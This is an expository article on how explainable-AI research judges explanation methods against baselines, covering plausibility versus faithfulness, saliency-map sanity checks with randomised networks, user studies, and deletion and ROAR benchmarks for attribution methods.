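# Baseline explanation methods and the assessment of usefulness in explainability research

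## What is a baseline explanation, and why does a claim of usefulness need one?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A modern neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network called one photograph a goldfinch and another a canary. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and usually one input, and returns an explanation of the model's behaviour.

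Some explanation methods, called attribution methods, give each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. For the goldfinch photograph, a simple attribution method calculates how sensitive the "goldfinch" score is to a small change in each pixel, and colours the pixel accordingly. This produces a heat map over the photograph, which might be bright on the bird's head and dark on the branches.

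A concept method describes a model through higher-level properties, such as stripes. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a researcher can feed it pictures of striped things and pictures of assorted other things, record its activations (the numbers its intermediate layers compute), and find a direction in those activations that separates the two sets. If moving the activations in that direction raises the "zebra" score, the explanation is that "stripes" count towards "zebra".

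A baseline explanation is the output of a simpler or better-established alternative on the same task, used for comparison with the proposed method's output. It may come from a ten-year-old technique, a random number generator, or an image filter that does not use the model. Whether a paper needs one depends on what it claims, and papers in this field tend to make several claims without distinguishing them.

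### Plausible, faithful, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Usefulness is a third property. It is how much the explanation improves performance on a stated task compared with the best alternative that takes little effort to produce. None of these properties guarantees another.

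Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification for each of the model's decisions. This training makes the text sound human without tying it to the model's computation, so the justifications are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They could still be useful. For example, if the model diagnoses skin lesions and the component has learned correct facts about them, a doctor who reads the justifications may catch a wrong diagnosis.

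Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a second case in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A heat map on a mammogram can be faithful and look right, yet only highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found and add nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. The same paper mentions counterfactual explanations, which give a change to the input that would alter the prediction. An explanation that a loan applicant would be approved if she were younger may describe the model perfectly without helping her.

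Suppose a chest X-ray model has learned to rely on a marker printed in the corner of the image. A faithful heat map will highlight that corner. The heat map will look broken to a radiologist, but it shows an engineer what to fix, so it is useful even though it is implausible. Nauta and colleagues relay the general point that an odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation method, and that we cannot tell which by looking at the explanation.

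Plausibility and faithfulness may still be related in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them in explanations written by language models, using another language model, GPT-4o, to judge plausibility. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even a well-established correlation would only describe a tendency, so a user with one convincing explanation still would not know whether it was faithful.

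People's feeling that they understand is also an unreliable measure of usefulness. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tend to increase people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on their measured understanding.

### Usefulness as a difference

To say that an explanation improves performance is to say that it improves performance over something. Written out, for a given task:

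gain = performance with the method − performance with the best cheap alternative

In a hypothetical experiment, participants look at photographs of birds and predict which of two species a network will name. Researchers call this task forward simulation, and Rong and colleagues list it among the most prominent tests of whether people understand a model. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Participants who see only the photograph reach 70%, because they can often recognise the species themselves and the network is usually right. A second group also gets an edge-detected copy of the photograph, which shows the outline of the bill and wing. An image filter can make this copy without using the network. This group reaches 80%. A third group gets heat maps from a new explanation method and reaches 81%.

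The new method's gain is 31 points over chance, 11 points over no explanation and 1 point over the edge-detected copy. Researchers could accurately report any of these figures as evidence that the explanations help, but the figures support very different claims. Of the 31 points, 20 come from what people can do with the photograph alone, 10 from a clearer view of the bird, and at most 1 from anything the heat map revealed about the network. Researchers who can choose the comparison can in effect choose the size of their result, so the formula requires a comparison with the best simple alternative, not just a convenient one.

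The one-point gain over the baseline is also the hardest to establish. With 1,000 independent answers in each group, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 81% is about 1.8 points, which is too large to distinguish a one-point gain from none. The same data would clearly show the 11-point gain over no explanation. Each group would need more than 12,000 answers for a one-point difference to reach two standard errors. A study large enough to detect an improvement over a weak baseline may therefore be far too small to detect one over a strong baseline.

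In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the ICML paper he co-wrote, Srinivas (2026) asks whether anyone can do something new with these tools "that is hard to do otherwise." He is not sure of the answer.

This test does not apply to all explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to serve some group of users, and largely spare research on model internals whose primary goal is scientific understanding. A bank that owes a customer the true reason for a refusal owes it even if the explanation doesn't help the customer do anything better. In both cases, the claim is that the explanation is faithful, so it should be judged on evidence of faithfulness.

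A different objection concerns timing. Nauta and colleagues report a worry from human-computer interaction research that user studies early in the design phase can stifle creative ideas. This seems right, but it is only an argument against recruiting participants too soon. Researchers can still include baselines at that stage, because an automatic test can score a random heat map as easily as a new one.

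### Five baselines

Beating a baseline rules out one alternative reason why a method appeared to work. Five baselines cover most of the alternatives that matter.

| Baseline | What stands in for the new explanation | What a win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing: people have only the materials of the task | People do just as well unaided |
| Placebo explanation | Something of the expected form with no information about the model, such as a random heat map | The mere presence of an explanation changed people's effort or confidence |
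| Model-blind explanation | Information about the input or the data, made without consulting the model, such as an edge-detected image or a map of where objects usually sit in photographs | A hint about the picture did the work |
| Outputs-only baseline | A display of inputs with the model's predictions, and nothing from inside the model | Watching the model's behaviour teaches people as much |
| Established method | The output of an existing explanation method, such as a plain gradient heat map | An older method would have done as well |

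Experiments with people usually use a no-explanation condition as the baseline. Mohseni et al. (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, found it in the majority of the study designs they reviewed. Its weakness is that the group shown explanations receives more than information about the model. That group also has an extra object on the screen, a reason to look longer and a signal that somebody thought the system worth explaining. Mohseni et al. report a proposal to use a placebo explanation instead, which could offset participants' general tendency to favour explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) presents the hypothesis that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied than no explanation.

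Placebo and model-blind explanations both contain no information about the model, but a model-blind explanation can still inform people about the input. An edge-detected image, unlike a random heat map, shows real features of the photograph, and in the bird experiment this led to a ten-point improvement. A method that beats only the placebo may therefore be helping people find the bird without telling them anything about the model.

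The outputs-only baseline is most relevant to methods that examine a network's internals. Suppose an engineer can work out from twenty photographs and their predicted labels that the network confuses goldfinches with canaries. To be useful, a catalogue of the network's internal concepts must help her learn something more, or reach the same conclusion sooner.

Machine-learning researchers most naturally compare a new method with an established one, since they are used to ranking methods against each other. This comparison can mislead on its own. Two heat-map methods may differ reliably from each other while both do worse than an edge filter, and a paper that compares only those two methods will seem to show progress.

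Automatic tests, which involve no participants, also need baselines. Nauta and colleagues describe a common test, incremental deletion, in which the tester removes features from the input in order of their importance scores and records how the model's output changes. They include a comparison with a random ranking. Without that comparison, a steep fall in the output is hard to interpret, because removing features in any order will eventually destroy the prediction.

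### A control and a setting that share the name

A baseline comparison compares a method's explanation with the output of another procedure for the same model and input. Researchers also use a randomised-network control, which keeps the method but changes the model. They replace the network's learned weights with random ones and run the method again. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot be showing anything that the network learned.

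Nauta et al. credit this check to Adebayo et al. and call it necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. They recommend several random draws in case two maps look alike by chance. The check cannot replace a baseline, because a method can respond strongly to the network's weights and still help people no more than an edge-detected photograph does.

The other source of confusion is purely verbal. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, needs a reference input x′, often an all-black image, to stand for the absence of information. The method moves in small steps from x′ to the real photograph x and adds up how steeply the output responds to each pixel along the way. The score of pixel i is

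(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the photograph. The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output. Because of the first factor, a pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero against a black reference, however much the network relies on it. A different reference input gives a different heat map, and sometimes a different result on automatic tests. Papers on the method usually call x′ the "baseline". It is a setting inside one explanation method and competes with nothing, so "reference input" is the safer name.

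### How explainability papers evaluate themselves

If usefulness needs a comparison, it matters how often papers make one. In the most recent large count, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, though their results table also includes one conference from 2025. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed a study with human users.

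These figures count what papers claim, and the language model did not judge whether a test was any good. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from roughly 69% to 97%, and because there were 20 questions, the check gives almost no information about the model's accuracy on any one of them. The gap between 77% and 11% is large enough to remain despite considerable error, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

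Nauta and colleagues manually reviewed 312 papers from an earlier period, all of which introduced an explanation method at one of twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. They also found that 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study, though fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field. The share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%. The later figure of 11% does not necessarily show a decline, because the two surveys covered different conferences and selected papers differently.

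*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports a much lower number. Of the 18,254 explainable AI papers found in a database search, 128, or 0.7%, validated their explanations with people. (The laboratory's news page gives 126, but the paper's tables give 128.) The team read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user interview" or "human feedback". They counted every other paper as having no user study, even if it had one, so 0.7% is better taken as a minimum. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%.

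They report that in many of the evaluations in the 128 papers, participants either answered yes or no to whether the output was explainable, or chose between the new explanation and one that was clearly worse, with grammatical errors or flawed logic. The second design includes a baseline, but one so weak that almost any explanation would beat it.

Practitioners' judgements rest on similarly weak comparisons. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods how far the method had helped them reach their goals. Twenty-six said it had helped moderately or significantly, but respondents were not asked whether something simpler would have helped as much. Only 4 had evaluated correctness with a user study, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

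None of these surveys counted how many papers compare a new method with a random, placebo, model-blind or outputs-only baseline. The closest figure comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who report that 74% of papers claim to benchmark against existing explanation methods. They asked a language model to choose between benchmarking and introducing a completely new approach, although a paper can do both, and the question covered only the last row of the table above. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) estimates that "very few" studies use placebos.

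## Can people tell a good explanation from a baseline's by looking at it?

Papers usually introduce a new attribution method with a few heat maps that highlight the right part of a photograph, and a third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only such examples. The more often a baseline would have produced an equally convincing heat map, the less these examples should persuade a reader.

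### What a convincing picture is worth

Suppose a heat map comes either from a method that is faithful to the network or from a baseline such as an edge filter, and the reader starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the method is faithful once the reader has seen that the map looks plausible:

P(faithful | plausible) = 0.5 × p_F / (0.5 × p_F + 0.5 × p_B)

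Here p_F is the share of a faithful method's maps that look plausible, and p_B is the same share for the baseline. Suppose a map is equally likely to come from either method. If p_F and p_B are both 0.9, the probability that a plausible-looking map came from the faithful method is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, so its plausibility doesn't help the reader tell which method produced it. If p_B is only 0.3, the probability rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

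A paper that shows only its own maps gives readers some idea of p_F but none of p_B. To measure p_B, someone has to show people the baseline's maps for the same photographs. The same is true of any judgement by eye, whether a radiologist is rating a heat map or a researcher is naming a learned concept.

Faithful maps can be ugly, so p_F, the share of them that look plausible, may be lower than the baseline's share. If 40% of faithful maps and 90% of the baseline's maps look plausible, seeing a plausible map lowers the probability that it is faithful from 0.5 to about 0.31.

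A plausible map is even weaker evidence when the researcher picks the examples. In the favourable case, with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the baseline has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of producing at least one plausible map from ten photographs, if the photographs are independent. If the researcher prints the best of the ten maps, seeing a plausible one raises the reader's probability only from 0.5 to 0.51.

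### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of an edge detector with the maps that common attribution methods produced for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Some of the methods' maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's. The edge maps could also highlight features that seemed relevant to the predicted class, so a viewer who expects an explanation can easily read one into them.

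Because the two could not be told apart by looking, the team used the randomised-network control. In their main version, cascading randomisation, they first randomised only the weights nearest the output and recomputed the map. They then randomised the next layers down as well, continuing until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone, with similar results.

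The team used four measures to compare each new map with the original. The first two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The team computed it once with signs, since a pixel can count for or against a class, and once on absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the local patterns of two images, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To find out how unrelated maps would score, the team compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

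| Method | How it makes the map | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | Changes (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | A weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activation maps, with weights from the gradient | Changes (pass) |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's own value | Outline survives, signs do not |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients summed on the way from a reference input, times the pixel's difference from that input | Outline survives, signs do not |
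| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back to the image | Hardly changes (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Hardly changes (fail) |

The results in the two middle rows are mixed. In the Integrated Gradients map of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. The absolute-value correlation also stayed high, but the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the user looks at the shape or the signs. Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut either, because its SSIM scores were at the top of the plot with those of the two methods that failed.

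The team ran guided backpropagation on an X-ray from a competition to predict children's ages from their bones, using one trained network and one with completely random weights. The two resulting maps are virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who found the first map convincing would have found the second convincing too, even though it came from an untrained network.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST), and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to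 most of the digit, and the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input kept the digit's shape. The researchers thought an analyst could well mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

### How the photograph gets into the map

Multiplying random numbers by an image is enough to reproduce the image's outline. Suppose a digit's ink covers 20% of an image, with ink pixels at 1 and background pixels at 0, and the image is multiplied separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. Both products are zero across the background, so their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58, even though no network was involved. With the signs kept, the correlation is zero. The same difference between absolute and signed values appeared for Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, holding the input fixed and randomising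 the gradient, and found that the input's structure dominated the product, especially for images that are mostly black.

They also considered a model that is only a weighted sum of the pixels. If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, as it should be, but Integrated Gradients gives a noisy version of the photograph.

A convolutional network's architecture can produce outlines in a gradient map even without multiplying the gradient by the image. The network slides small filters across the image and passes each result through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a network with one 3×3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are switched on. Over an even patch of sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes, so the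 edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

Guided backpropagation goes further and partly reconstructs the image. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this for a small network with random weights. Each filter w responds to a patch y of the photograph if w·y is positive, and a weight v connects that response to the class score. The gradient for the patch is the sum of v × w over the filters that responded. Because the random v's are negative as often as positive, the terms cancel and leave noise.

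Guided backpropagation replaces v with max(v, 0), so the terms no longer cancel, and their sum is roughly an average of the filters that responded to y. Those filters point in many different directions, but each leans towards y, so their average points along y. The reassembled patches therefore approximate the photograph, whichever class the user asked about. The approximation becomes very good with enough filters, which for 3×3 colour filters means about a thousand.

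The proof does not carry over directly to trained networks, so Nie and colleagues tested one, the image classifier VGG-16. For each of 10,000 photographs, they picked two classes at random, computed a map for each class, and measured how much the two maps differed. The gradient maps differed much more than the guided ones. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda so that it looked the same to a person but the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map barely changed.

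Guided backpropagation does depend somewhat on what the model has learned, though. On a VGG-16 with random weights, it reproduced every fine detail of a cat photograph, while on the trained network it left out much of the background. Nie and colleagues traced the difference to the convolutional layers, whose trained filters discard patches without certain patterns, such as edges. Randomising the final, fully connected layers left the map practically unchanged. The map therefore contains some information about what the network's filters let through, but very little about why the network predicted one class over another.

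### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can determine the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may reasonably highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have a single object in the centre.

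They therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from the obvious one. In one task, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a fixed group of classes that included the espresso. A network trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77, which was possible only if it learned to ignore the other photograph. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on this network, but it highlighted both halves on a random network and on a standard network without the extra training. Guided backpropagation also passed a test using digits with an added shape, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape.

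The evidence is example maps judged by eye, the practice under criticism, but here the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Their result is also compatible with the class-insensitivity that Nie and colleagues found. Training on the pairs may have changed which patches the filters let through, so the maps can differ between two networks but stay the same for two classes within one network. The comparison between classes may be the one that matters to someone debugging a single network. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it, but they argue that the test is too weak to separate the methods once researchers control for the task.

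Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe a conflict between two kinds of evidence about explanation methods. They replaced regions of a photograph with blurred copies and checked whether the regions with high scores were the ones that affected the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP both do badly when researchers use randomisation to rank methods.

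One lies in the similarity measure. For two patches A and B, taken from the same place in the two maps, SSIM is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the second factor almost vanishes. A low SSIM counts as success, so a generator of random heat maps gets a nearly perfect score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues bears this out, since two unrelated noise maps had an average SSIM of 0.00023. Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise and not from any sensitivity to what the network learned.

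The other reason is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, and in the LRP maps grass and water stayed irrelevant while the outline of a fish stayed relevant. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output, in which case a faithful explanation should barely change either.

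This argument could account for similarity in the middle of the cascade but not at its end. By then every weight is random, as in the X-ray example, so no trained layer is left to produce the resemblance. The task may still produce some of it, as Yona and Greenfeld argued, and so may the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues allowed that we could learn something about the architecture from an explanation that the weights don't affect.

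Binder and colleagues also mention earlier work in which Integrated Gradients went from failing the sanity check to passing it once the researchers kept the signs in its maps. This hardly refutes the 2018 paper, which also reported the signed result, but it does mean that the method fails only when its maps are displayed without signs.

### What the test can still show

People and the randomisation test tend to miss different baselines. People reject random noise at once, though it passes the test, but they may accept an edge map, which fails the test because it is identical for every network. Requiring a method to pass both checks would rule out many poor methods, but not all. For example, a photograph multiplied by fresh random numbers still shows the object's outline to a viewer, and its signed correlation with the next such map is zero, so it passes both checks. Running the method twice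 on the same network would reveal the problem. But a program that explained nothing could pass that check too if it derived its random numbers from the network's weights.

The test is therefore best used to reject methods, and only on tasks where a trained and an untrained network should give different maps. The comparison should include a fully random network, and the results should cover both signed and absolute maps. Even then, a difference between the maps shows only that the method is sensitive to something in the weights, which may or may not be what drove the prediction. A significance test against many randomised networks can show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, but it does not resolve that uncertainty.

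Researchers also disagree about how much change is enough. Adebayo and colleagues looked for maps that differ "substantially". *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising the layer brings SSIM below 0.99, a cut-off based on research into when people perceive two images as different. A method whose maps had an SSIM of 0.95 would count as sensitive under this rule, though many readers would call the maps the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects, and infers that a method will not help with debugging if its map stays similar after randomisation. Judging by the evidence from the espresso task, researchers need to check the task before they make that inference.

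Recent papers follow no settled practice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to its new method, finds low similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Passing the test doesn't justify that conclusion, because noise would also have passed.

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) evaluate attribution methods on faithfulness, localisation and robustness, and guided backpropagation does well. One of their tests is the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation scored 0.887, the best of the older methods, while random maps scored 0.458. But guided backpropagation partly reproduces the input photograph, which gives it an obvious advantage in this test whether or not the network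 used the part of the object it highlights. The method is still used as a competitor despite the 2018 result.

In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace failed sanity checks to the mathematical assumptions built into each method, and ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the map. This seems right for Integrated Gradients. The multiplication that keeps the bird's outline in the map also makes the scores add up to the change in the output, so a user who wants that property has to accept the outline too.

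### A case where people could tell the difference

People sometimes recognise a baseline. *Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) adds a small module to an image classifier. The classifier divides the photograph into a 7×7 grid of regions, and the module learns which to keep. The classifier then predicts from the features of those regions only, and the kept regions serve as the explanation.

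The researchers cited Adebayo and colleagues on how easily people are fooled by their own heat maps, and included a check for this in their user study. They showed 62 unpaid volunteers a photograph of a cat, a dog or a bird with two explanations side by side. One was the module's explanation for that photograph, and the other was its explanation for a different, randomly chosen photograph, laid over this one. The volunteers judged the true explanation more reasonable 79% of the time and the mismatched one 6% of the time, and preferred neither in the remaining cases.

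Volunteers could tell the explanation from the baseline without knowing anything about the classifier, so this result is consistent with the argument so far. The baseline was a map made for another photograph, and it highlights the place where the dog stood in that photograph. In this one the same place may be grass, so a volunteer can reject the map just by seeing where the dog is.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the study found a low p_B for a baseline that ignores the photograph the viewer sees. This is good evidence that the module's maps depend on the image, but the study did not estimate p_B for a baseline that uses the image and ignores the model. A program that finds dogs in photographs and highlights their heads would presumably beat the mismatched map by a similar margin, without any access to the breed classifier.

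The wording of the questions also supports this. In a sample question, the volunteers read that two systems had learned to tell dog breeds apart and that the maps showed which parts of the image each system used. They were then asked which system behaved "more reasonably". They were taking the faithfulness of both maps on trust and judging plausibility, that is, whether the systems' behaviour made sense.

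The same caution applies to the study's main result, that volunteers preferred the module's explanations to Grad-CAM's by 71% to 14%. Baumhauer and colleagues call this strong evidence that their method will be a useful tool. They also compared both methods with LIME, which covers parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Grad-CAM agreed with LIME better than the module did on cats and dogs, with average rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.37, but the module agreed better on dog breeds and birds. Agreement with LIME does not prove an explanation correct. The preference figures also pool all three sets of photographs, so we cannot tell from them whether people's choices followed these differences.

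The module's design is a better argument for its faithfulness, because the classifier discards the features the module leaves out. But each feature in a deep convolutional network draws on an area of the photograph larger than its own grid square, so the network may still have used parts of the image that are dark on the map.

A user study could test more than how well a map fits the image by keeping the photograph the same and changing the network. Volunteers would compare the module's map for the trained classifier with the map from a module trained on a classifier with random weights or shuffled labels. If they still chose the first map 79% of the time, its appearance would carry some information about what the classifier had learned.

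## Do attribution methods beat random, edge and location baselines on automatic tests?

An automatic test scores a heat map by a fixed calculation, not by a person's judgment of how it looks. Researchers at Google Brain used such a test to compare attribution methods with baselines on three large collections of photographs, and three popular methods did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Later work has confirmed that some of these methods are weak but has also found faults in the test.

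### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the tester removes a photograph's pixels a few at a time, highest-scoring first. Removing a pixel means overwriting it with the matching pixel of a reference input, such as a black image. After each of n steps the tester records the network's output f for the class, and the deletion score is the average:

deletion score = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

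Here x₁ is the photograph after the first step, and xₙ is the reference input, with none of the photograph left. If the highest-scoring pixels drove the prediction, the output drops early and the score is low. An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high average is good.

Removing pixels at random can also cause a steep drop in accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%.

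Even if an attribution method made the network's output drop more steeply than random deletion did, the result would be ambiguous. A photograph with nine-tenths of its pixels painted one colour is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set, so the network's output is unpredictable. The output may fall because the removed pixels held the evidence for the class or because the painted pixels disrupt the network, and the deletion score does not distinguish between the two.

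### Removing pixels and retraining the network

To separate them, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used a trained ResNet-50 to compute a heat map for every training and test photograph. They then replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels ranked highest by each heat map with the photograph's average colour, trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered photographs, and measured its accuracy on the altered test set. Because the new network was trained on photographs with replaced pixels, these pixels no longer disrupt it. If its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels probably held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

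With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 0.5% without retraining. Disruption therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the original fall in accuracy. A network can recognise most ImageNet images from a scattered tenth of their pixels because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information.

The team tested 18 versions of attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Their two baselines were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. In ROAR, a better method causes a larger loss of accuracy.

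| Ranking | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation | One heat map per photograph | Worse than random at every share removed, on all three datasets; no better than Sobel |
| The same three, squared | Each score times itself | Slightly better than random |
| SmoothGrad | Average of the maps for 15 noisy copies of the photograph | Worse than random |
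| SmoothGrad-Squared | Average of the squared maps for the noisy copies | Far better than random and Sobel |
| VarGrad | Variance of the maps across the noisy copies | Far better than random and Sobel |

The three methods in the first row fell further behind random as the researchers removed more pixels. Their scores were also similar. With 90% of pixels removed, the best and worst differed by 3.62 points on ImageNet, 4.22 on Birdsnap and 5.17 on Food 101.

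Some of the methods' poor performance comes from how the rankings treated negative scores. Squaring can change the order of the scores only if some are negative, so the original rankings must have put pixels with strongly negative scores last, however sensitive the network was to them. Squaring moves those pixels to the top, and that alone raised the methods from below random to slightly above it. For a user who looks only at the size of a gradient, the methods therefore work slightly better than the headline result suggests.

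SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well for much the same reason as each other. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

Var(g) = mean(g²) − mean(g)²

For many photographs, the gradients of the noisy copies largely cancel, so the last term is small and the two methods produce nearly the same map. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why either method works so well and left the question to future research.

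Other studies have also found Integrated Gradients weak. ROAR takes a lot of computation (Hooker's team made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each), so other groups usually run it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Integrated Gradients poor at picking out the pixels that matter, while Grad-CAM and the paper's own method did significantly better than the rest. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy.

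### What ROAR rewards

ROAR measures something slightly different from faithfulness, and Hooker's team supplied a good example of the difference. They made artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contain the signal z that determines the label. Each data point is

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where η is noise shared by all the features, ε is separate noise for each feature, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, with a equal to zero outside the first four places. The team then removed features in the worst possible order, the 12 without signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the order were a good one. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 had gone.

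Hooker and colleagues took this as proof that retraining is needed. But the 12 features contain the noise η, so a linear model can use them to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. The model's best weights are proportional to a − d(a·d)/(d·d + 0.01), which is generally not zero for any of the 16 features. The original model relied on the 12, so a faithful explanation should give them some weight, and ROAR would penalize it for doing so. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heat maps, and that if two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

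A further problem is that the retrained network can detect where the painted pixels are. Suppose a heat map ranks a bird's outline highest. Painting those pixels grey leaves a grey drawing of the bird, and a network trained on thousands of such drawings may learn to recognise birds from them. Painting random pixels leaves no such drawing. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a ranking can do worse than random. A method that captured nothing about the network ought to score the same as random.

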